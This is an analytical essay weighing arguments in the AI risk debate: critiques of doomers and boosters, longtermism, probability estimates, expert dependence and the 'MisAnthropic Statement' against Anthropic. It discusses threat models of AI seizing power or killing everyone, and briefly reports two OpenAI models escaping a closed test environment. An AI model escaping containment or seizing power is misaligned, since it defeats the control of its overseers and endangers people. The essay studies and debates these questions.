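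4. People can refuse to use these products, regulate them and bargain over them at work, so no particular future is inevitable.
5. Boosters and doomers both need AI to be immensely powerful and inevitable.
6. So both lose their support.

This criticism is much better than one that groups positions by their ancestry, because it names a claim and gives reasons to reject it. Hanna also told KQED that doomers and boosters are often the same people or move in the same circles, but the argument is equally strong without that point about membership.

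Suppose a doomer puts the chance of AGI in the next twenty years at 0.8, the chance that people then fail to control it at 0.3, and the chance that this failure ends in catastrophe at 0.5. A booster agrees about the 0.8 and thinks AGI has a 0.5 chance of bringing enormous benefits. Bender and Hanna then persuade both that the chance of AGI is only 0.2.

| Estimate | If the chance of AGI is 0.8 | If the chance of AGI is 0.2 |
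|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (× 0.3 × 0.5) | 12% | 3% |
| Great benefit (× 0.5) | 40% | 10% |

Both estimates fall by three quarters, which matters to a government deciding whether to spend money on AI or on flood defences. But great benefit is still a little over three times as likely as catastrophe, so the change doesn't help anyone decide which camp is right about AGI.

These numbers are invented. Bender and Hanna say that real estimates also come from fantasy rather than data. They describe a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", meaning their probability that AI will kill us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna's criticism is fair for many such estimates, and it applies to both camps, because Schumer also asked for everyone's "p(hope)".

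The two estimates shrink equally only if the other numbers stay the same. If AGI takes longer to arrive, researchers may have more time to learn how to control it. If that lowers the 0.3 to 0.2, the chance of catastrophe drops to 2% while the chance of great benefit stays at 10%. Some catastrophes also don't require AGI. If the doomer had added two percentage points for terrorists misusing weaker systems, the total would fall from 14% to 5%, because the criticism doesn't apply to those two points.

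To decide between the camps, a critic has to dispute a number they don't share. Konstantinou does this in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with almost any goal would seize power to achieve it. Konstantinou replies that they conflate seeking power with seeking as much power as possible. Conquering the city might make it slightly easier for him to cross the street, he says, but wanting to cross the street doesn't compel him to conquer the city. If he is right about AI, the 0.3 or the 0.5 in the doomer's estimate should fall, and the booster's 40% can stay the same.

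### Whether both camps hold the premise

Brennan doubts that the camps agree on how powerful AI will be. According to Religion News Service, Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, while many safety advocates expect it to be able to kill everyone or to build a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun that collects its energy.

If Brennan is right, a critic who shows that AI will never matter more than the internet refutes the safety advocates but not Andreessen. A critic who shows that AI will matter less than the internet refutes both, because an AI that could build a Dyson sphere would also be at least as transformative as the internet. Bender and Hanna need this second, harder result if they want their criticism to apply to everyone. However, other accelerationists expect more from AI than Brennan's Andreessen does, including Verdon, who looks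 forward to Dyson spheres.

Inevitability is a worse fit. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on the most advanced AI research, which would make little sense if they thought nobody could stop that research. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, play clips of Senator Bernie Sanders complaining that governments have neither paused AI development nor agreed a treaty on it. Sanders and Yudkowsky may think disaster is coming unless governments act, but that is a reason to act. The case for a ban depends on one of Bender and Hanna's own slogans, "None of this is inevitable."

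The argument for building AGI first depends on the premise that somebody will build it whatever careful people do. If Bender and Hanna are right that people can prevent it, that argument fails, but the warning about what AGI would do if somebody built it is unaffected.

In a clip on the podcast, the physicist Max Tegmark points out that zoo animals are in cages because people are smarter than they are. Hanna doubts that intelligence explains who dominates whom, and Bender remarks that plenty of viruses and bacteria can "take us out". Bender's remark weakens Tegmark's analogy, but it also weakens step 2 of her and Hanna's own argument, because a virus has no mind either. Even if a chatbot has no mind, we still have to ask what it can do when someone connects it to a bank account or a laboratory.

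Bender answers on the podcast that an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself) is a text generator connected to other software, so that random actions happen in the world. That was a reasonable worry about early agents. If it were still a good description, agents would rarely finish a difficult job.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Remote Labor Index* by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that one of its new models had reached 41.3%.

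In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so readers don't have to rely on fluent prose that could mislead them, and the proof is correct whether or not anyone imagines a mind behind it.

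Bender and Hanna were writing in late 2024, before any of this, and Step 3 is now much harder to defend. *"The AI Con" Con*, a blog post attacking the book, offers one explanation for what they missed. It objects that they consider only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, and ignore what it learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results.

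The evidence still falls well short of what either camp predicts. An agent matches a professional on only 41% of freelance jobs. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs its models for users. On Bender and Hanna's podcast, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal lists the parts of her job that she thinks no machine can fully do, such as mentoring people and negotiating between them, and neither a proof about waves nor a finished freelance project shows that she is wrong.

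The rule also works in the other direction. If someone raises their estimate of the chance of AGI from 0.2 back to 0.8 because of the new results, both estimates quadruple. Neither doomers nor boosters can use the proof to show that the other side is wrong.

### Two meanings of existential risk

In *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and Hanna say that doomerism also rests on effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism. They describe these ideologies as the view that we should discount the harm people suffer today to save "billions of trillions" of people who may live one day. If every warning about AI depended on that premise, anyone who rejected it could ignore all the warnings.

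Torres makes a more careful version of this argument in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, which separates two meanings of "existential risk". The ordinary meaning is the risk that every human being will die, while the one Bostrom introduced is the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential. Torres quotes a version in which Bostrom describes that potential as "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable.

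The two meanings often agree, but not always. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, also by Torres, quotes Bostrom as writing that permanently losing the chance to transform human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Bostrom would also count it as an existential catastrophe if machines that weren't conscious replaced us. The table applies both meanings to four possible futures.

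| What happens | Do humans die out? | Existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI kills everyone and fills the planet with unconscious machines | Yes | Yes |
| A nuclear war kills five billion people, and the survivors rebuild | No | No |
| The world bans human enhancement for ever, and people live contentedly on Earth | No | Quite possibly |
| Everyone happily turns into a conscious digital posthuman | Yes, if only *Homo sapiens* counts | No |

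Torres then argues that nobody should care about existential risk in Bostrom's sense, because the future at stake, with as many as 10⁵⁸ digital people living in computer simulations, isn't worth wanting, and trying to build it would hurt most people alive now. But Torres agrees that we should care about extinction in the ordinary sense, because "you, your family and friends and everyone else" would die.

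An estimate that AI poses a 10% existential risk may include outcomes in which nobody dies. For example, six of the ten percentage points might be for extinction and four for futures like the one in the third row. A reader who has no desire for posthumans can subtract only the four points for those futures.

Torres's separate reason for crossing out the six in 2023 was that nobody had given a plausible account of how an AGI could kill everyone. Bostrom had imagined tiny factories producing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots, and Yudkowsky had imagined artificial bacteria that hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once. When critics call such stories incredible, doomers can reply that a superintelligence would invent things that look like magic to us, as a smartphone would to a Neanderthal. Torres answers that once we allow magic, anything is possible, and we can no longer say what the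 AI would do.

That is a fair answer to anyone who claims to know the outcome, but it applies to the boosters as well. If we can't say anything sensible about what a superintelligence would do, we can't say that it would cure ageing or end poverty. Torres has since moved closer to the doomers on this point, in the review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### Counting only people alive now

About 8 billion people are alive, so a 3% chance of killing all of them amounts to 240 million expected deaths (0.03 × 8 billion). To get that figure, we need to assume only that each death would be bad and that a 3% chance of a loss counts for 3% of the loss. Someone who thinks that future generations don't matter can accept the figure, as can someone who would be happy for humanity to die out peacefully in a few centuries.

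In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *The AI Con Quotes*, Bender and Hanna write that by existential risk, doomers "really mean" a risk to well-off, white, Western and able-bodied people. That may be true of some doomers' motives, but it doesn't describe the 240 million people, more than half of whom would be in Asia, where most people live.

Torres says that the field of AI safety emerged directly from the longtermist movement. Even if that history is right, the field's arguments needn't have longtermism as a premise. We can check by removing longtermism from the argument and seeing whether the 240 million changes.

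Longtermism does become a premise in some other arguments. The size of a risk isn't the same as the amount of good we can do by working on it, because most of the risk may remain whatever we do. Suppose that a charity can save a life for $5,000, so that $1 billion saves 200,000 people. Whether we should spend the $1 billion on AI safety instead depends on how much it would reduce the chance of extinction:

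| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only the 8 billion alive | Also counting 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | About 10 trillion |
| 1 in 40,000 | 200,000 | About 250 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | About 100 million |

With a reduction of one in a thousand, AI safety easily beats the charity even without counting future people. At one in 40,000, the two are equal. Below that, AI safety wins only if we count people who don't exist yet. So an argument for a project with a tiny chance of success usually needs longtermism, and a critic who refutes longtermism defeats that argument.

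Torres objects that if an enormous loss can outweigh any improbability, then we should never sneeze, in case the next sneeze blows up the universe, and we should hand over $5 to a mugger who threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe. Philosophers call the second case Pascal's mugging. Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements treat it as a paradox to solve, and that people who worry about AI don't think the chance of danger is one in a billion. Most of them expect very powerful AI well before 2100.

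Brennan is right that a 3% risk isn't a Pascal's mugging. Someone who gives $1,000 towards the $1 billion in the first row reduces the chance of extinction by perhaps one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that saves eight lives in expectation, compared with a fifth of a life if the same $1,000 went to the charity. A small probability isn't suspicious in itself when it is one donor's share of a project worth funding as a whole, but it becomes suspicious when the whole project has almost no chance of working or when nobody has any evidence for the number.

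Longtermism is also a premise of the claim that extinction is incomparably worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. Torres cites an estimate that 3 billion people would survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, so about 5 billion would die. If we count only the living, killing all 8 billion is 1.6 times as bad as killing 5 billion. To make it thousands of times as bad, we have to include the descendants that the survivors could have. Yudkowsky included them when asked how many people may die to prevent AGI. He answered that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, because then there is "still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

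Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war over AI may not depend on counting future people, though. Konstantinou reports that he puts the odds of doom at 99.5%, which gives nearly 8 billion expected deaths. A war that was certain to prevent them would be the lesser evil even if we counted only the living. For somebody who puts the odds at 3%, a policy that removed the danger from AI but made such a war five percentage points more likely would cause 250 million expected deaths and prevent 240 million. They would have to count future people to support it. So Torres's criticism of longtermism may apply to that person, but a critic of Yudkowsky would need to show that 99.5% is far too high.

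### Yudkowsky and Verdon

In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres calls the worldviews of Yudkowsky and Verdon "identical twins" apart from one significant difference. Both men want to build a superintelligence, and both want posthumans to spread through the universe and build swarms of solar collectors around the stars. Torres says both are also willing to see our species disappear. The difference is that Yudkowsky wants the superintelligence to share our values, so he wants to stop development until we know how to achieve that. Verdon doesn't mind what it values as long as it is conscious.

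In late 2023, Torres had listed the differences differently, with the size of the danger as the most significant. Verdon put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". Verdon also wanted civilisation to use as much energy as possible, while longtermists wanted it to contain as much value as possible.

The disagreement about danger may be connected to the disagreement about values. Verdon has said that his movement wants to minimise the existential risk to "life itself", which for him includes machines. Suppose an AI kills everyone and then fills the galaxy with conscious machines that have no interest in anything people care about. Yudkowsky would call this a catastrophe, but Verdon might call it a success. If so, his "near zero" is not a prediction that we will survive. To find out whether they disagree about the facts, someone would have to ask them both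 how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone now alive.

Suppose Torres is right about everything the positions share. We can test whether the hope for a posthuman future is a premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's warning by looking for people who hold one without the other.

Many people don't accept both the transhumanist hope and the warning about AI. Konstantinou strongly disagrees with the authors' transhumanism but still thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss them. Torres despises the hope but accepts much of the warning. Verdon shares the hope and rejects the warning, as Yudkowsky did when he was young. Konstantinou reports that in 1998 Yudkowsky wrote of a possible conflict between humans and superintelligent machines, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." Yudkowsky later changed his mind about the danger but kept the hope.

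So Yudkowsky holds this hope, but the warning doesn't depend on it. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes Bender and Hanna making a similar claim about doomers in general: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." They mean that nearly all doomers think developing AI is good on balance and that many have built careers on it, which, if true, is a fact about doomers rather than superintelligence.

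Torres's most alarming evidence is Yudkowsky's remark on a podcast that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. Brennan objects to calling Yudkowsky pro-extinction, and told Religion News Service that he is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" Brennan has met. They disagree partly about whether people could survive as digital copies (the fourth row of the earlier table). Brennan thinks a copy with your memories and personality could still be you, so people would have survived in a world of such copies. Torres thinks they would have died out. Either way, the remark is a good reason not to let Yudkowsky choose humanity's future alone, but it gives us no reason to think that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be safe.

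But Yudkowsky's plan for what follows a halt relies on the hope for a posthuman future. He would stop now and build a superintelligence once people know how to align it. Without that hope, he loses his main reason to build it, though he could still cite diseases it might cure. Verdon loses more, because he wants to hurry so that intelligence spreads across the galaxy as soon as possible. The case for stopping gets stronger, if anything, since a person who never wanted posthumans gives up less by waiting. If Torres's attack on the hope succeeds, it is therefore a good argument against Verdon's acceleration and for making Yudkowsky's halt permanent, which is what Torres wants.

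## When shared sources reduce the weight of agreement

Most people can't check for themselves how hard it is to align an AI system, so they tend to ask how many well-informed people are worried. That count can mislead them when the warnings share a source. If a hundred people give the same warning, but ninety-nine of them got it from the hundredth, a listener has heard only one independent warning.

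Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) gives the example of cheating in a logic exam. You peek at the answers of three friends who are about equally good at logic. Anna has written "not-p", while Beth and Chad have written "p". The majority favours p, but then you remember seeing Chad copy from Beth. You now have only one independent answer on each side and no reason to prefer either.

If a critic shows that AI doomers all learned from the same few people, the doomers' agreement counts for less as evidence, but those few people's arguments are no weaker than before.

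### Ten experts and one source

Suppose a listener initially gives a claim about AI a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten experts then endorse it. Each is twice as likely to endorse the claim if it's true as if it's false, so each independent endorsement doubles the odds.

| Where the ten opinions come from | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate sources | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
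| Three separate sources | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| One source | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Before anyone endorses the claim | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, whereas one source doubles them only once, however many people repeat it. A critic who traces all ten experts to one source therefore reduces a near certainty to something less likely than not. But the listener should still be more confident than at the start. To bring the listener back to 20%, the critic also has to discredit the source, for example by showing that she chose her answer at random.

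The critic can push the listener below 20% only if the source is anti-reliable, meaning she is more likely to endorse the claim when it's false than when it's true. If she were twice as likely to endorse it when it's false, her endorsement would halve the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, or about 11%. A long record of predictions that were wrong more often than guesses would have been might show this, but a history of who taught whom can't.

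The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 999 would reach about 51% with ten separate sources but only 0.2% with one. So two people who start from different odds can agree completely about who copied whom and still reach very different probabilities.

### Whether a follower adds anything

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that the agreement of blind followers adds no evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but a listener who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them, however many there are.

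His proof works with the same kind of odds as the table. Suppose X has endorsed a claim and we have already adjusted the odds. When Y agrees, we multiply them by this ratio:

(chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

A blind follower always agrees, whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true if Y adopts X's opinion only 40% of the time, but does so just as often when X is wrong as when X is right. The ratio is then 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence for X's opinion only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong than when X is right.

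People can meet that condition even if they learned the claim from X. Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections X missed, and agree only after answering them. Goldman expects scientists to do this quite often, so he gives some weight to their numbers. But he wouldn't tell a novice to believe creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

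Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that we don't need a special rule about dependence. In Barnett's retelling, she argues that if Chad copied Beth's answer after double-checking it, or after making sure that Beth was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that Beth got it right. If he copied without thinking, we can ignore him because he was being irrational. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt illustrate Lackey's view with two experts who separately read the same new book and come to believe what it says. Each applied their own training to the book, so a novice has more reason to believe it after hearing from both experts than from only one.

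David Coady, another of Goldman's critics, argues, roughly, that followers choose their gurus. Someone who never questions the guru's opinions may still have been careful about whom to follow, and in that case a large following is some evidence that the guru is reliable. The strength of that evidence depends on what attracted the followers. Patients recommend a doctor who makes them better, but a guru who tells people that they alone understand the future may be popular whether or not that is true.

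Barnett accepts much of this but thinks we still need a rule about dependence. Suppose millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. Dawn uses a different method, based on head movements, which is also right 90% of the time. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say it's male, the two answers are equally likely. The millions haven't copied each other, and none of them is irrational. Their numbers don't matter because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree. Barnett counts two opinions as completely dependent if, before hearing either, we could have been certain of one given the other.

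By this test, the forecasts of ten people who have never met count as one opinion if they all extend the same graph of computing power in the same way. A critic therefore can't measure dependence just by looking for shared offices and friendships.

Most real cases fall between copying and independence. To use some of Barnett's figures, suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad checks her answers and corrects half of her mistakes without changing any of her correct answers. If p starts at 50%, Beth's answer raises it to 83%, and Chad's agreement raises it to 91%. If Chad had solved the problem by himself and was as reliable as Beth, his agreement would raise it to 96%.

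The ten AI experts can also fall between full independence and blind following. Suppose nine of them learned an argument from the tenth. Each of the nine was certain to accept it if its conclusion was true, and had a one in five chance of spotting the flaw if the conclusion was false. If they don't all overlook the same things, the experts' agreement should bring the listener's confidence to about 79%. That is well below the 99.6% that ten independent judgments would justify, but far above the 33% that would be justified if the nine had followed the tenth blindly.

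### How much AI safety researchers depend on each other

People who worry about AI share many sources. A few communities built the field around effective altruism and the idea of existential risk. They spread their ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Many of their members read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky's long series of blog posts. Open Philanthropy funded much of the work and employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how these researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

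Shared sources make agreement within the field more predictable, and so less valuable as evidence. They don't show that its members are blind followers, who would presumably have given similar estimates. Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5%, while Carlsmith first put the risk at about 5%. In 2022 another funder, the FTX Future Fund, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about AI. It's hard to say whether such a prize attracts honest criticism or flattery, but people who wanted only agreement would have had little reason to offer it.

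Selection may be a bigger problem than copying. Suppose 1,000 people read *Superintelligence*, and the 100 who are convinced join a forum about AI risk. Anyone who polls the forum will find nearly perfect agreement, even if every member thought hard about the book. To judge how much weight that agreement deserves, we would have to ask the other 900 why they weren't convinced, but no one has a record of who they are.

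### Warnings from outside the movement

Some warnings about AI came before the Extropian movement, so they could not have been derived from it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, wrote that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines.

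The three sources aren't fully separate. Good had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, and Turing mentioned an earlier source, Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Good also doesn't fit neatly among the doomers, because his paper begins by saying that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both drew on Good, so a listener who has already counted him should give their agreement on the same idea less weight. None of the three had seen a machine that could do much, so their views would be guesses even if they were independent.

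The changes of mind by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are probably better evidence. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he said he had previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. The same year, Bengio said he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries but now expected it within 5 to 20 years. By Barnett's test, these changes are strong evidence, because the two men's earlier opinions gave little reason to predict that they would join the doomers. Bengio cites Bostrom, but someone who considers an argument after a long career in the field is more like Goldman's critical listener than like Chad.

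The biggest change in Hinton's and Bengio's views was how soon they expected very capable AI. That is more relevant to whether AGI is near than to whether it would pursue goals of its own. The two have also known each other for decades. LeCun, who has the same credentials, still thinks fears about AI risk are overblown.

Surveys reach many more people outside the movement. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A researcher who answers 5% thinks catastrophe is unlikely, so these answers shouldn't double anyone's odds that it will happen, but they count against the idea that only longtermists take the possibility seriously.

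The figures are shaky. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that the disaster would happen because humans couldn't control AI, even though a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. Many respondents evidently had no settled estimate, and the survey took place three years ago, before any of the results described in the last section.

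AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, has received money from Open Philanthropy. That funding might have affected which questions it asked, but most respondents had no connection with the funder.

### Signatures and sources

Fortune (2026) describes an open letter that employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. The signatories asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the signatory list with 1,134 names. Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI and 191 for Google, together 93% of the total.

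If each signature raised the odds by just 1%, and all were independent, the letter would multiply the odds by about 80,000. A listener who started at 20% would end up at roughly 20,000 to 1. Hardly anybody reads an open letter like that, and they are right not to, since colleagues hear the same news and talk about it at lunch. Counting each company as one voice would be too harsh, though, because an engineer who tests models may know things that somebody at the next desk doesn't. Seventy of the signatories left public comments, and reading those would probably tell us more than counting names. (The next section considers what their employers stood to gain.)

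The critics depend on each other too. Bender and Gebru co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", Gebru co-wrote the TESCREAL paper with Torres, and Hanna works at the institute that Gebru founded. A reader who comes across all four in different magazines therefore hasn't found four independent sources.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, makes a similar complaint about the people who attack AI safety on social media. He says industry insiders and political groups are promoting many of the attacks, though he grants that well-funded groups also spread warnings about AI. If he's right, a reader should treat those attacks as coming from far fewer independent sources than the number of posts suggests. That moves the reader back towards their earlier view, but it doesn't show that the warnings are true.

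### Believing the whole package

People who share sources often agree about many unrelated things. Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, sees this as a problem for political partisans. Americans who agree about gun control also tend to agree about abortion and taxes. Joshi calls these issues orthogonal because an opinion on one doesn't commit anyone to an opinion on the others.

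A partisan who takes her party's side on every one of several unrelated issues is justified only if her party is reliable about them. But if the two parties give opposite answers to yes-or-no questions and hers is right 90% of the time, the other is right only 10% of the time, which is much worse than tossing a coin. It's hard to see what could make so many people so consistently wrong about unrelated subjects. The partisan should therefore suspect that she formed her opinions for some reason other than the evidence.

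One reply is that the issues may be related. Someone who distrusts governments can oppose both high taxes and strict gun laws for that reason, without being biased.

*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) offers another reply, that people who trust their own side may be trying to get things right. If certain people have been right about what I can check, it makes sense to believe them about what I can't. But partisans may count people as right just for sharing opinions they already hold, and then each side will find the other unreliable.

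An essay in Phenomenal World argues that the choices behind polarization aren't irrational. It compares polarization to overfishing, which can happen even when each fisherman makes sensible decisions. This argument gives more reason to think partisans are intelligent than to think their beliefs are accurate.

Joshi's puzzle also has a partly mathematical answer, because a side can be wrong about most of the *disputed* questions without being perverse. Suppose one side is right 90% of the time, the other is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will both be right on 54 and both wrong on 4. They will disagree on the other 42, and the better side will be right on 36 of those. The weaker side does better than chance overall but is right on only 14% of the disputed questions. A partisan could accept all this and say that hers is the better side,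 but she would then need a reason that her opponents couldn't give just as easily for theirs.

Every camp in the AI debate has a package of beliefs like this. A devoted reader of Yudkowsky's blog posts may come to believe that AI will probably kill everyone, that doctors should freeze the dead in case someone can revive them later, and that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. A critic may believe that chatbots understand nothing, that training them on books without permission is theft, and that worrying about extinction distracts people from present harms. An accelerationist may believe that AI will change everything, that it will be safe, and that regulation does more harm than good.

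Some of these beliefs support each other. If AI is sure to be safe, for example, there is no need to regulate it for safety. Others are unrelated, such as whether a chatbot understands a novel and whether its makers should have paid the novelist. Someone who holds an entire package of beliefs should be less sure of the parts they haven't looked into, but they can't use Joshi's argument to work out which part is wrong. The argument also has less force where the beliefs are weakly correlated, as they often were in Field's survey of AI experts.

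Agreement is more informative when it comes from someone who breaks with their own camp. Torres's agreement with Yudkowsky about uncontrollable superintelligence should carry more weight than the same opinion from another reader of Yudkowsky's blog. But the agreement isn't fully independent, because Torres used to be a longtermist and may have learned the argument then.

### When opposed camps agree

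On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, writers and activists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control or give a few people too much power, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

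The signatories include Soares, who wants a halt to research on superintelligence, and Verdon, who wants to hurry towards it. Torres also signed, having once placed Yudkowsky and Verdon on the same spot of an imaginary map and stood more than five feet away. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, as saying that its supporters "disagree on almost everything". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

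No single founder, funder or vision of the future explains why the statement's signatories agree, unlike in the cases usually described by critics who group AI risk arguments together. A reader can't dismiss the signatories' judgement of Anthropic by refuting longtermism, because Torres rejects longtermism and still signed. Nor can a reader dismiss it as hostility to technology, since Verdon signed too.

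But this agreement may be less surprising than it looks, because each camp already had its own objection to Anthropic. People who want to halt AI object to any company that races to build it. Accelerationists object to companies that lobby for regulation. People who think talk of superintelligence is hype object to a company that uses it to attract investors. If they would all have signed whether or not Anthropic was safe, Goldman's ratio is close to 1, even if no camp copied another. Each objection may still be justified, but we have to examine the reasons for it to find out.

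Counting a thousand sources would also be a mistake, because one organisation led the effort and people could only sign the text or not. As with the forum about AI risk, we don't know how many others read it and declined to sign. At best, the statement is like the table's row for three separate sources, with roughly one per camp.

Some of the accusations hardly depend on the signatures. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. Anyone can check that by comparing the old policy with the new one. It is harder to settle whether the company's lobbying was self-serving, because that requires a judgement about motives.

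"Safe" can also mean either safer than the alternatives or safe enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote three weeks earlier that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The signatories say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but not that any of them is safer, so their statement gives no ranking to someone choosing between AI companies.

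The agreement also doesn't support the claim that advanced AI will escape human control. The signatories attribute that warning to Anthropic and don't say whether it's true. Someone who thinks the warning is nonsense could still object to a company that issues it and then hurries to build the technology it warns about. Verdon's signature isn't evidence that he now fears extinction. Presumably, if Anthropic closed, he would want its rivals to speed up, while Soares would want them to stop.

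## When a speaker's interests count against a warning

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors. Other critics say that companies warn that AI might end the world in order to make their products seem impressive, or to get regulation that would shut out their rivals. These charges could be true even if the warnings are also true.

Suppose a roofer knocks on your door and says you need a new roof. He would earn $15,000 from replacing it. You might draw any of three conclusions:

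1. His word isn't worth much.
2. His reasons are no good.
3. Your roof is fine.

The first conclusion is sensible. The second depends on his reasons. If he points to a damp patch on your bedroom ceiling, you can check it yourself, whatever his interest in the sale. If he says his moisture meter gave an alarming reading while he was up there alone, you have only his word for it, so his interest in the $15,000 is a reason to doubt the reading too. The third conclusion doesn't follow, since plenty of people who want to sell a roof approach homeowners who need one.

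### How much to discount a speaker's word

A speaker's interest matters because it changes how likely they would be to give a warning if it were false. Hahn, Harris and Corner note in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional ways of evaluating arguments leave out the reliability of the source, and that a Bayesian approach can include it. The table does this with invented figures for a listener who initially thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being real.

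| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| Gains by warning | 90% | 75% | 23% |
| Loses by warning | 20% | 2% | 71% |

The warning from the speaker who gains by it is nearly worthless, but it still doesn't lower the listener's estimate, because he isn't anti-reliable.

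However, silence from the same speaker would be informative. He stays silent 10% of the time if the danger is real and 25% of the time if it isn't, so his silence should lower the estimate from 20% to about 9%. Anyone who thinks AI companies profit from frightening people should therefore find it reassuring when one of them stops warning them, though few critics seem to.

Which row an AI executive belongs in is a factual question. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products. A cigarette manufacturer who warned the public about cancer in 1955 would have belonged in the bottom row. Critics put AI executives in the middle row because they think danger helps sell AI, unlike cigarettes. That is plausible for investors, who may want a share of anything powerful enough to be frightening, but less plausible for a hospital choosing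 software or a legislator deciding whether to restrict AI. The same warning can help a company with one audience and hurt it with another, so knowing that the speaker runs a company isn't enough to determine the row.

### Arguments that rest on the speaker's word

Most arguments about AI contain some steps that readers can check and others that they have to take on trust. Readers can check Carlsmith's six premises, but they mostly have to take his percentages on trust, because these report his own judgement, and his employer at the time funded work on AI risk. A suspicious reader can replace the percentages and still have an argument to answer.

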